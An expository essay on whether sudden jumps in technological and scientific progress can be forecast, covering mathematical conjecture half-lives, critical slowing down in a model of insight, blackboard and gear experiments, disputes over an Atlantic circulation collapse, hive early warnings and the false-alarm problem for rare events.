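Progress might jump more often when it depends on new concepts than when it depends on engineering, since an idea can arrive all at once while a machine usually improves part by part. Grace lists this as an open question, and the ten large, robust events provide little evidence either way. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor of 1987 both followed major changes in basic physics. The *Great Eastern* and the Pyramid of Djoser were mainly much bigger versions of existing things. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris in 1918 from 75 miles away, may have been possible for some time before the German army wanted a weapon to frighten civilians and would accept poor accuracy. The George Washington Bridge could go in either group, because its designers used a new theory of bridges but a crossing at that site was also unusually valuable.

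The count also leaves out how many conceptual advances produced no jump, which a researcher would need to know to compare the two kinds of progress. Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 advances in basic science as important as those behind nuclear weapons and superconductors, though probably many fewer led immediately to a new ability. Technical trends had about a quarter as many discontinuities per trend as product trends. This seems to count against the idea, but engineers can raise a technical measure without any new concept, and a new product may depend on one.

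In Park and Magee's view, a field's underlying ideas can change while its performance continues along the same exponential curve. They looked for such changes in patents, scoring each patent by whether it joined different lines of earlier work and how much of its knowledge survived in later patents. In simulated patent networks, this score ranked an artificial breakthrough among the top three patents at least 96% of the time, which is less surprising because they had designed the breakthrough to have both properties. The score also worked on the real patents behind an important sensor for magnetic storage. The method can't give advance warning because it relies on later patents.

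### How long mathematical conjectures stayed open

None of the 38 trends measures understanding directly. Mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved, come closer, since each has a date when it was proposed and many have a date when they were settled. AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated the list in 2020, and estimated how long conjectures stay open (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*).

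The researchers estimated how long conjectures stay open with a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each unsolved conjecture for as long as it has existed. Averaging the waiting times of only the solved conjectures would give too short an answer. Suppose there are ten conjectures, and someone solves one after 20 years. The estimated share still open is then 9/10. Four others are still open but only 50 years old, so they drop out of the calculation at 50 years, leaving five. If someone solves one of these five after 80 years, the estimated share falls to 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%.

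The resulting curve closely fitted a constant hazard, meaning that an open conjecture has the same chance of being solved in any year, however old it is:

share still open after t years = e^(−ht)

The fitted half-life was 117 years, so the hazard h is ln 2 ÷ 117, or about 0.6% a year. A conjecture then has about a 6% chance of being solved within ten years and a 26% chance within fifty. Under this model, the chance of a solution doesn't depend on a problem's age, so a conjecture that has been open for 300 years is as likely to be solved in the next decade as a new one.

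Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures that people remember. The estimated half-life could therefore be too long for ordinary problems, if problems became famous because they were hard, or too short, if people forget old conjectures that nobody solved. The estimate also averages over centuries in which the number of mathematicians and their tools changed greatly. It can't account for a new method of solving problems, such as the AI systems whose abilities reached an inflection point in the summer of 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

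## Critical slowing down, worked through on a model of mathematical insight

A base rate is the same for a mathematician who is stuck and one who is about to see the answer. An early warning signal should show when an answer has become more likely than usual. Many of these signals rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Scheffer and colleagues explained the theory for systems such as fish stocks and the climate, and Tabatabaeian and colleagues applied it to mathematicians working at blackboards. Their model of insight has a single equation, so a reader can use a calculator to work through each step from the theory to the warning signal.

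### Why recovery slows down

A system can stay in one state for a long time only if it tends to return there after a small disturbance. Near a stable state, the remaining distance usually shrinks by the same fraction in every unit of time:

distance after time t = starting distance × e^(−kt)

Here k is the recovery rate. The system makes up half the distance in one unit of time if k is 0.7, and in ten units if k is 0.07.

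At a stable state, the upward and downward pushes on the system balance. A little below it the upward push is stronger, and a little above it the downward push is stronger, so the system returns after a small disturbance. Many systems also have a tipping point some distance away, where the pushes balance again but any small step carries the system further off. As conditions change, the two points may move towards each other. The net push is zero at both, so when they are close together it has little room to grow between them, which is why k falls before a transition. When they meet, the stable state disappears and nothing brings the system back. In the simplest example that Scheffer and colleagues work through, k is directly proportional to the distance between the two points, so halving the distance doubles the recovery time.

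One way to use this is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery. That is impractical for most natural systems, but chance events disturb them all the time, and the effects of those events also change as k falls.

One effect is on the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Over a very short time Δ, recovery shrinks each distance by a fraction kΔ, and so shrinks its square by about 2kΔ. Suppose that random shocks meanwhile add s²Δ to the average square. The variance settles where the gains and losses are equal:

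2k × variance = s², so variance = s² ÷ 2k

If the shocks stay the same and k halves, the variance doubles, because the system has not recovered from old shocks when new ones arrive.

Slow recovery also makes each reading more like the one before it. A reading is what remains of the previous distance plus the effect of newer shocks. The share that remains after one unit of time is e^(−k), which is also the correlation between readings one unit apart. That correlation is about 0.50 when k is 0.7 and about 0.93 when k is 0.07.

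Scheffer and colleagues therefore list slower recovery, higher variance and higher correlation between successive readings as possible warnings. The mathematics holds for a broad class of models, and they cite controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells that showed slower recovery. These results do not establish whether a mathematician's understanding belongs to that class.

### Looking for the signal in a record

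Researchers usually look for these changes with a rolling window. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 readings. The forecaster first removes the slow trend, because a steady rise would otherwise count as variation, then calculates the variance and correlation for readings 1 to 200, 2 to 201, and so on. If the method for removing the trend also uses only earlier readings, the forecaster could have calculated every value at the time. When Scheffer and colleagues did this for a simulated animal population under increasingly heavy harvesting, both measures rose well before the population collapsed.

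A common way to summarise such a climb is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of values:

tau = (pairs in rising order − pairs in falling order) ÷ all pairs

Of the ten pairs in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, nine rise and one (5 and 4) falls, so tau is (9 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.8. A sequence that always rises has a tau of 1, and one with no overall direction has a tau near 0.

A high tau can arise by chance, even if the underlying system is not changing. Neighbouring windows in the example share 199 of their 200 readings, so their variances are almost the same. The results therefore drift smoothly up or down, and a long drift can produce a large tau. The choice of window and filter also affects the result, and Scheffer and colleagues called for reliable statistical tests of whether a rise is significant.

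### A model of insight with one equation

Tabatabaeian and colleagues represent understanding by a number, U, which runs from 0 for total misconception to 1 for perfect understanding. It changes at this speed, apart from small random shocks:

dU/dt = g(1 − U)² ÷ (0.1² + (1 − U)²) − U(1 − U)

The first term is the drive to innovate, which raises understanding. The drive is almost equal to the control parameter, g, when U is low, is still 90% of g at U = 0.7, and falls to half of g at U = 0.9. The second term is functional fixedness, the tendency to hold on to one's first idea of a problem, which pulls U back towards 0. It is weak near both ends of U's range and strongest at U = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

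The model has a threshold because the pull of the old idea never exceeds 0.25. A drive much weaker than this cannot carry understanding past the middle. Once the drive is slightly stronger than the pull at every point on the way, the person does not stay confused.

The resting points are the values of U at which the two terms are equal. When g is 0.26 and U is 0.5, for example, the first term is 0.26 × 0.25 ÷ 0.26, which is 0.25, and the second is 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. To estimate k, one can move U a small distance from a resting point and calculate how fast it returns. From 0.01 away, U returns at a speed of about 0.0078 when g is 0.10, so k is about 0.78. When g is 0.26, the average speed from the two sides is only about 0.0004, so k is about 0.04. The same method gives the other rows here, and the formulas for variance and correlation supply the last two columns:

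| g | Confused state (U) | Tipping point (U) | Recovery rate k | Variance, relative to g = 0.10 | Correlation one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | none | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 4.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.96 |

The distance between the confused state and the tipping point shrinks from 0.53 to 0.04 over the last three rows, and k stays close to 0.9 times that distance. The confused state disappears when g is just above 0.26. Understanding then climbs from about 0.52 to about 0.96, where the model has an "enlightened" stable state.

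Tabatabaeian and colleagues say that both states exist when g is between 0.1 and 0.26. The upper end is right, but the equation has an enlightened state only when g is above about 0.18, so at 0.1 confusion is the only state. This error does not affect the warning signal, which depends on the upper end.

The table also shows when the warning would arrive. In the simulations, g rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3, reaching 0.20 halfway through a run, 0.25 after three-quarters and 0.26 after four-fifths. The variance has risen by only about 70% by the halfway point, and most of the increase comes as g goes from 0.25 to 0.26.

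Nobody is likely to see the full twentyfold increase in variance, however. If random shocks make U vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 when g is 0.10, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.045 when g is 0.26. U is then only 0.044 from the tipping point, so an ordinary fluctuation would already have carried it across. The variance also takes time to build up when recovery is slow, and g keeps rising in the meantime.

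### What the model hides, and what it assumes

Tabatabaeian and colleagues describe average understanding in the model as staying quite low before the insight, so that someone who looked only at the average might not expect a sudden change. But U in the confused state rises from 0.11 to about 0.52 before that state disappears, so nearly half of the total improvement comes before the apparently sudden insight. Anyone who could observe U directly would see it rise faster as the threshold approached. A forecaster who extended that curve would still miss the size of the jump, but would see that something was happening. The change is hidden partly because nobody can observe U.

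The equation guarantees the model's warning signal, so the signal is not evidence that real insights have one. Tabatabaeian and colleagues adapted the equation from ecology. When it is written in terms of misconception, 1 − U, instead of understanding, it is the same, apart from scale, as the equation Scheffer and colleagues use for a harvested population. Misconception grows back like the population, and the drive to innovate removes it like hunting or fishing. Ecologists already knew that this population recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears collapse. Tabatabaeian and colleagues say that the model is an illustration and not a realistic account of how people think.

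The model links hidden understanding, U, to visible behaviour. Each simulated session has an imaginary blackboard with 25 inscriptions, such as equations or diagrams. One randomly chosen set of probabilities determines how a completely confused mathematician moves between the inscriptions, and another determines how an enlightened one does. At intermediate values of U, the model mixes the two sets in proportion.

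To measure how unpredictable these movements are, Tabatabaeian and colleagues use surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(P)

P is the probability of a movement, estimated from the movements just before it. Surprisal is 0 bits for a movement that was certain, 1 bit for one with a probability of a half, 2 bits for a quarter and 3 bits for an eighth. The researchers chose this measure because a list of movements between equations and diagrams has no natural variance.

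Over 24 simulated sessions, tau between g and the standard deviation of U was 0.94, which means that 102 of 105 pairs were in the expected order. Tau between g and surprisal was 0.75, so most, but not all, of the signal in understanding also appeared in behaviour. Surprisal averaged 0.86 bits just before the simulated insights and 0.75 bits at other times.

The extra fluctuations in U may not have caused the extra surprisal in that result. Suppose that a confused mathematician always goes from the diagram to equation A, and an enlightened one always goes from it to equation B. When U is 0.11, the choice is split 89% to 11%, and the average surprisal is 0.50 bits. When U reaches 0.50, the choice is even, and the average is 1 bit. After the insight, when U is about 0.96, the average falls to roughly 0.26 bits. Surprisal would rise before the insight and drop afterwards even if U rose without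 fluctuating, because someone halfway between two ways of seeing a problem mixes two habits. Tabatabaeian and colleagues argue in a supplementary analysis that larger fluctuations will often raise surprisal too. Both effects would be useful to a forecaster, but only the fluctuations are a sign of critical slowing down.

### Six mathematicians and 24 insights

The main experiment used recordings of six mathematicians, who each attempted two problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition. An earlier analysis of the recordings, *Mathematical insights as novel connections* (Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues, 2022), describes the participants as completing PhDs at a research university. They worked for up to an hour and could think aloud.

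One problem is to prove that among any twelve numbers between 1 and 12, some three are the side lengths of an acute triangle. A proof can follow from a single observation. If no three of the numbers formed an acute triangle, then with the numbers in order of size, the square of each would be at least the sum of the previous two squares. The squares would therefore grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...). The twelfth Fibonacci number is 144, so the largest number would have to be more than 12, which is impossible. A solver who has not yet thought to compare the squares may have very little to show for a long period of work.

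A researcher who did not know the hypothesis watched the videos and marked every shift of attention from one inscription to another, judging by the mathematician's gaze, gestures, speech, writing and erasing. A second person marked each spoken insight. The 12 sessions lasted just over four hours in total and contained 24 insights. The full corpus, which includes pilot work, contains 4,653 shifts of attention.

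Tabatabaeian and colleagues calculated the surprisal of each shift from the mathematician's behaviour over the previous 60 seconds. One mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers. After looking at it, she usually turned to a nearby list, a move with an average surprisal of 1.2 bits. About 30 seconds before an insight, she went from the line to a triangle on the far side of the board instead. Given her recent behaviour, that move had a probability of 0.11, which is a surprisal of about 3.2 bits.

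Across all sessions, surprisal averaged 1.23 bits just before an insight and 1.07 bits at other times. The rise began more than two minutes before the exclamation. The difference in probability is modest, since a move with 1.07 bits of surprisal has a 48% chance and one with 1.23 bits has a 43% chance. Surprisal was even higher just after the insight, at 1.25 bits, and then dropped steeply.

Tabatabaeian and colleagues checked the result against 500 shuffled versions of the corpus. Each version kept the times of the shifts and the number of visits to each inscription, but randomised which inscription the mathematician turned to at each time. The real rise before insights was larger than expected from the shuffled data (P = 0.03), so it is unlikely to have come only from the number of inscriptions on the board or from bursts of activity. But shuffling also destroys every ordinary habit in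 a mathematician's behaviour, which makes it a rather easy comparison to beat. A harder test would leave the sequence intact and move the insights to random times, to see how often an equally large rise comes before an ordinary moment.

In the earlier analysis, surprisal was also higher before insights, averaging 2.14 bits in the minute before one and 1.98 bits away from insights. These figures are higher because that analysis compared each shift with everything since the start of the session. Surprisal measured this way also rose by 0.06 bits a minute, so half an hour of ordinary work would add far more than an approaching insight. The 60-second comparison removed most of this drift and is much better for a warning.

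New drawings and equations do not explain the signal. In the earlier analysis, mathematicians added an inscription in 3.5% of interactions in the minute before an insight, compared with 7.4% at times away from one. They seem to have put their ideas on the board first and then found new connections between them.

### What the unpredictability might mean

Critical slowing down is only one possible explanation. The mathematicians may have noticed that they were getting nowhere and deliberately looked for new connections, as some books on problem solving recommend. The change in behaviour would then be a choice and would not require a hidden state to be losing stability. According to Scientific American's *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings*, a half-formed idea may have led solvers across the board, or frustration may have sent them searching until something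 there sparked the solution. Tabatabaeian and colleagues discuss both kinds of explanation, but their recordings can't distinguish between them.

The explanations have different consequences for forecasting. If a half-formed idea causes the new movements, the signal should be rare when no idea is on the way. If frustration causes them, people should also produce the signal when they search and find nothing, which is how most searches on very hard problems would end. The mathematician and complexity researcher Cristopher Moore suggested to Scientific American that researchers combine the statistics with in-depth interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking. Interviews might reveal a deliberate change of tactics, though people often can't explain how an insight came to them.

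The timing is also uncertain, because the recordings show when someone said "aha", which may be later than when the idea arrived. In the 2022 paper, Tabatabaeian and colleagues treated the minute before the exclamation as part of the insight, and cited the view that an insight begins before the person is aware of it. The later paper treats similar behaviour as an early warning. If the idea has already begun to form when surprisal rises, an observer may still learn of it before the mathematician does, but the lead time before the actual change in understanding is shorter than two minutes and could be zero.

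### Earlier experiments with gears

Damian Stephen, James Dixon and their colleagues had looked for similar signals in a simpler kind of discovery. Participants saw a picture of connected gears, were told which way the first one turned, and had to predict which way the last one would turn. The researchers recorded participants' finger movements during the task (*Increase in Mutual Information During Interaction with the Environment Contributes to Perception*). Most people began by tracing the motion from gear to gear. Later, many noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, so they could alternate between clockwise and anticlockwise.

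The researchers measured the disorder of the movements with recurrence analysis, which finds stretches where a movement closely retraces its own earlier path. Their measure of disorder, entropy, is zero if all these stretches are the same length and about 1.58 bits if there are three stretches of three different lengths. Entropy rose and then fell before people discovered the alternating pattern. Stephen and Dixon (2008), in *The Self-Organization of Insight*, argued that insight is the spontaneous formation of a new structure, of the kind that physicists study in fluids and other systems. *The nonlinearity of pupil diameter fluctuations in an insight task*, a later study of children, notes that the group also reported 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, just before a discovery.

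In an eye-tracking version of the task, students could use a better short cut. The last gear in a chain turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd, and the opposite way if it is even. Of 33 students, 22 discovered this rule. The entropy of their eye movements rose and fell more sharply over the six problems before the discovery than it did before other problems. Response times and accuracy did not signal the discovery in advance. The students answered most problems correctly even before they found the rule, so their scores alone would have given a forecaster little evidence that the discovery was coming.

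This study came closer to a forecasting test than the blackboard study did, because it used the pattern across past problems to predict whether a discovery would come on the next one. It also included people who never found the rule. But the group fitted its analysis to the same data it was trying to explain, and did not report how many warnings a given threshold would have produced for people who then discovered nothing.

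The warning signal also took a different shape in the two lines of work. In the gear experiments, entropy had already begun to fall when the discovery came, whereas surprisal at the blackboard peaked after the exclamation. An alarm triggered only by a fall would have missed the blackboard insights, and one triggered by any rise would have sounded too early in the gear task. The difference may come from the measures or from how each study dated the discovery. Either way, researchers can't apply a rule from one task to the other without retesting it.

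The gear studies offer one piece of evidence that the blackboard recordings cannot, because in one experiment the researchers changed the conditions. *All the Right Noises* reports that half the participants saw every problem in the same place on the screen, while the other half saw the problems in randomly varying positions. Both groups eventually found the short cut, but the second group found it faster. The theory predicts this, since larger shocks should push a system out of an old state sooner. A more ordinary explanation is that tracing gears that keep moving around the screen may be tiresome enough to make people look for an easier method.

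### From a difference in averages to an alarm

Using the blackboard signal as a warning would require choosing a level of surprisal at which to raise the alarm. Tabatabaeian and colleagues did not choose one and published no false-alarm rate. How useful such an alarm would be depends on how much surprisal varies from one minute to the next.

Suppose an alarm is meant to predict an insight within the next minute. The 12 sessions contained about 245 minutes, and at most 24 of them came just before an insight, so an alarm at a random time would be right about 10% of the time. Now suppose that one-minute averages of surprisal follow bell curves centered on 1.23 bits before insights and 1.07 bits at other times, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 bits. An alarm set to sound at 1.23 bits or above would sound in 12 of the 24 minutes before insights. It would also sound in about 26% of the other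 minutes, which is 58 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be right.

If the standard deviation were 0.1 bits, the false-alarm rate would be about 5%, and half the warnings would be right. Both standard deviations are invented for the example. The published averages are compatible with both an alarm barely better than chance and a fairly good one.

Tabatabaeian suggested to Scientific American that a computer might one day track mouse or eye movements to avoid interrupting someone who is close to a breakthrough. Even a fairly inaccurate alarm might be good enough for that, since delaying an email for two minutes does little harm if no insight follows.

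The researchers also made no predictions about sessions they had not already analysed. A simple test of such predictions would set the alarm level using five of the six mathematicians, apply it to the sixth, and repeat until each had been left out once. This would show whether one level works for different people, which is doubtful because the mathematicians varied considerably in how they used the board. The data and analysis scripts are public, so other researchers could run this test without filming anyone, though 24 insights would still leave a wide margin of error.

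## Transitions without warning and warnings without a transition

The one-equation model of insight gives a warning because its confused state loses stability gradually. Many sudden changes happen without any slowing down beforehand, and the usual warning statistics can also rise when no change is coming. Anyone using these statistics in a new field therefore has to ask what kind of transition to expect and how often they would give false alarms.

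### Four ways out of a valley

People often picture a stable system as a ball in a valley, with the ball's position representing the system's state. Disturbances push the ball up the sides, and it rolls back. The next valley is another stable state, and the ridge between them is the tipping point. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides sudden changes into those caused by a loss of stability, by random noise, and by a driving condition that changes too fast. First-order phase transitions, known from physics, are a fourth kind.

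When a system loses stability gradually, the valley becomes shallower until it disappears. As its sides flatten, the ball takes longer to roll back, and this slowing gives a warning. Shallow lakes are a standard example. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes how such a lake can be clear and full of water plants or murky with algae, and how a build-up of nutrients can tip it from clear to murky. Cutting the nutrients to their earlier level may not clear the water, because the lake is by then in the murky state's valley.

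A random kick can carry the ball over the ridge while the valley keeps its shape. Recovery is as fast just before the kick as it was earlier, so there is no slowing down to detect. Ashwin and colleagues describe a simple climate model, studied by Sutera, in which random weather moves the Earth between a warm and a cold state about once every 100,000 years. The model matches the average timing of the ice ages but does not explain their regularity. If ice ages did come purely by chance, a forecaster could estimate how often the climate shifts but not when it will shift next. Many real cases combine a valley that is getting shallower with random kicks, since a smaller kick can then carry the ball out.

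A driving condition can also change too fast for the system to keep up. In this case the valley keeps its shape but moves sideways, and the ball trails behind the lowest point. For a valley moving at a steady speed, the simplest model gives:

distance behind = speed of the valley ÷ recovery rate

Suppose the recovery rate is 0.5 a year and the ridge is 4 units from the lowest point. If the valley moves 1 unit a year, the ball settles 2 units behind the lowest point and stays in the valley. At 3 units a year it would settle 6 units behind, so it crosses the ridge first. The recovery rate stays at 0.5 in both cases. Real slopes often flatten towards the ridge, so a lower speed may be enough to make the ball cross. In one example that Ashwin and colleagues solve exactly, the critical speed is a quarter of what this formula gives.

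The response of peat soils to warming may depend on how fast the climate warms. Microbes give off heat as they break down peat, and in some models this heat escapes if the climate warms slowly but causes a runaway release of carbon if it warms quickly. Some changes that depend on speed in this way may show warning signs, but forecasters can't count on seeing them.

In a first-order transition, a neighbouring valley becomes deeper, and so more stable, than the one the ball is in, but nothing special happens to the shape of the ball's own valley. Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, point out that recovery times therefore give no sign of the transition. The ball can stay where it is for a very long time. Diamonds last, for example, because the barrier between diamond and graphite is so high, even though graphite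 is more stable at everyday temperatures and pressures. Slowing down appears only if conditions keep changing until the old valley is about to disappear, and in most materials random motion carries the system over the barrier before then. The model of grokking in which a generalising state overtakes a memorising one would belong in this group.

Systems slow down near a second-order transition but do not jump when they cross it. As iron cools towards the temperature at which it becomes magnetic, its magnetisation takes longer to settle after a disturbance. Below that temperature, the magnetisation grows smoothly from zero, and heating the iron reverses the change. A forecaster who correctly detects slowing down may therefore be detecting a gradual, reversible change.

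### When the signal rises for another reason

Variance can rise because shocks have become larger. Doubling their size quadruples the variance even if recovery is as fast as before. The correlation between successive readings is a useful check because larger shocks alone do not change it, but it does rise when shocks last longer.

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) gives the Amazon rainforest as an example. Since 2005 the forest has had three droughts of a severity expected once a century, and these alter the warning signals. Better instruments can also mislead analysts. A newer satellite sensor adds less random error, so successive readings become more similar even if the forest has not changed. The variance also falls, so an analyst who sees similarity and variance move in opposite directions should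 suspect the sensor.

### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Researchers often test warning signals on historical records of systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that selecting only collapsed systems can itself create a signal, because some of them may have collapsed by chance.

They compare the mistake to one in a Californian criminal case. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968 because, among millions of people, several innocent ones might match. Similarly, a stable population is very unlikely to die out by chance in any one period, but someone who searches history for collapses will find the cases where this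 happened.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that recovers from ordinary losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. Conditions stayed the same throughout, so no tipping point was approaching. They picked out the 266 runs in which the population collapsed anyway and looked at the data from before it crossed the threshold. In many of these runs, the variance and the correlation between successive readings climbed much more steadily than in otherwise identical runs without a collapse. Because the population tends to recover from losses, it can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick series of them. Such a series keeps moving the population in the same direction, which raises the correlation, and takes it far from its average, which raises the variance.

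Although the populations did collapse, Boettiger and Hastings argue against counting these warnings as successes, because a collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast, given the strong pull back to the normal level. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large excursion can mislead in this way, even one that ends in recovery. Similarly, someone working at a blackboard could get an idea from a chance look at an unrelated diagram. An unusual movement would then come just before the insight, even though no mental state was losing stability.

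Boettiger and Hastings got better results by fitting an equation for a system approaching a tipping point. With this method, they found no significant approach to a tipping point in any of the 266 runs, but they warn that the method may also be prone to the error. Researchers can avoid the error entirely by repeating experiments, provided that they keep the runs in which nothing happened.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

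The best-known attempt to estimate the date of a transition from these signals is *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023). This circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, and its collapse would make northern Europe much colder. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the paper used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute, subtracting twice the change in the global average to allow for global warming.

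Variance and correlation in 50-year windows had risen above their earlier range. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen then fitted an equation in which a control parameter moves at a steady rate towards the point where the present state disappears. They estimated that it would reach that point around 2057 if emissions continued as usual. The 95% interval was 2034 to 2128 in their preprint and 2025 to 2095 in the published version, which *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) cites. After finding two errors in their estimation file, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) later posted new code in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*.

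Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tried the method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that cannot tip, with random shocks that gradually became longer-lasting. The method gave a tipping date for every record. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen might not have dated all of these records, because they estimate a date only after finding a significant rise in the signals. But longer-lasting shocks can raise the signals too, so that first step may not screen out such systems.

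The method did better than two alternatives when Ben-Yami and colleagues tested it on a simulated system that met all its assumptions. The real climate is unlikely to meet them. For example, the method assumes that the warming effect of carbon dioxide keeps growing at a steady rate, which would happen only under an extreme emissions scenario.

The early data are another weakness. In *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Chen and Tung (2023) criticized a 2021 study by Boers that reported warning signals in eight indirect measures of the circulation. They objected that its method needs more than 120 years of data and that ocean observations were very sparse before the 1950s. They added that two of the measures had the wrong sign. Boers also co-authored the critique by Ben-Yami and colleagues, who accept that past data can show a loss of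 stability but reject tipping dates calculated from them.

Studies using other methods have also raised concern. In *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023) simulated a collapse in a state-of-the-art climate model and found that the usual statistics depended on which stretch of the simulation they analysed. They proposed monitoring the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic instead, and concluded that the circulation is on its way to tipping. In *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimated that a collapse could occur between 2040 and 2065.

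Studies from 2025 reach different conclusions about warning signs of a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) concludes from both kinds of evidence that the circulation is nearing a threshold. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) analysed 50,000 simulated collapses and found that the standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, Lohmann (2025) modelled a circulation in which water sinks in two northern regions and the sinking can stop in one before the other. Different measurements from the same model gave different trends, making it hard to tell whether a partial or full collapse was coming, or when. A collapse remains a serious possibility, but the evidence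 does not support a forecast of the year or even the decade.

### How often the signals have worked

Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that applied early warnings to real data. The results were positive in 67.8% of the papers, negative in 3.4%, mixed in 24.7% and inconclusive in 4.8%. A paper counted as positive if it identified a warning, so these figures are not hit rates. They are open to the selection error, because most of the papers looked back at a transition that researchers already knew about. Researchers are also less likely to publish a failure.

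The papers used 65 kinds of signal, 44 of them only once. Rarely used signals tended to have positive results, while common ones such as variance had results of every kind. Specialised signals may work better, but the same pattern would appear if researchers had tailored some of them to a transition after seeing it. Reliable detection can be difficult even in simulations that satisfy the theory's assumptions, according to *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012).

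A fairer test also includes similar systems that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compares five mite-infested honeybee hives that collapsed with five treated hives that did not. It scores each signal by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen hive that collapsed above a randomly chosen hive that survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

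| Signal | AUC, daily average temperatures | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between successive readings | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The sophisticated signals did no better than guessing, and they often rose in healthy hives too. A simple fall in temperature did slightly better, though ten hives are too few for precise figures. It was reasonable to think the theory might apply, since mathematical models of a colony do slow down before the colony collapses.

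Neural networks trained on simulated transitions can combine many weak warning signs. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems*, Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2022) trained such classifiers on a simple grid model of a magnet. On new runs of the same model, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for first-order transitions and over 99% for second-order ones. The 96% is surprisingly high, since first-order transitions should give no warning. One likely reason is that the simulations kept changing the conditions until the old valley had become shallow.

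The classifiers usually beat variance and correlation on the magnet model, but their AUC on abrupt shifts in four climate models ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5. In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues, 2025), classifiers again did nearly perfectly on familiar systems but sometimes no better than chance on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers are therefore an improvement where researchers can simulate the system they care about. It is hard to see how anyone could simulate a field of research for this purpose.

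### Alarms for rare events

How far to trust an alarm depends on how rare the event is. Suppose an alarm sounds in 80% of the years with an event and 10% of the years without one, which would be far better than anything in the hive study. Over 10,000 years, it would perform as follows:

| Frequency of events | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year in 10 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
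| One year in 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| One year in 1,000 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The alarm multiplies the odds of an event by eight in every row, because 80% is eight times 10%. Based on past conjectures, a famous mathematical conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, and the alarm would raise that to about 4.6%. The last row uses the average technological trend in the AI Impacts data, which had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump each year.

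For half the alarms in that row to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%, or one false alarm per 1,250 uneventful years. Researchers could confirm that rate only with thousands of uneventful years of data, pooled from many fields. A weak alarm can still be worth having if responding to it takes few resources. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert could help a beekeeper who gets it a month early.

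### What data a field of research would need

A forecaster looking for critical slowing down in a field of research would need a measure that returns to a stable level after a disturbance. Whatever is driving the field towards a transition would have to change much more slowly than the measure recovers. The forecaster would also need many readings within each recovery time and a record that spans many recovery times.

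The record has to be long because readings that resemble each other carry less information about the variance. For frequent readings, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a formula equivalent to this:

typical error in the variance, as a share of its true value = √(2 × recovery time ÷ length of record)

The error in estimated variance is 20% for a record 50 recovery times long and 50% for one that is eight recovery times long. A rise in correlation can take more data to detect than a rise in variance. At the stage in the Atlantic model when 50 years of data are enough to detect the rise in variance, detecting the rise in correlation takes about 75. In the simulations by Proverbio and colleagues, significant signals took about 1,600 days (over four years) to emerge, while infested colonies can collapse within one or two years.

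Readings that are too far apart can miss the signal completely. If a field has a recovery time of one month, the correlation between yearly readings is practically zero, and it is still below 0.003 after the recovery time doubles to two months.

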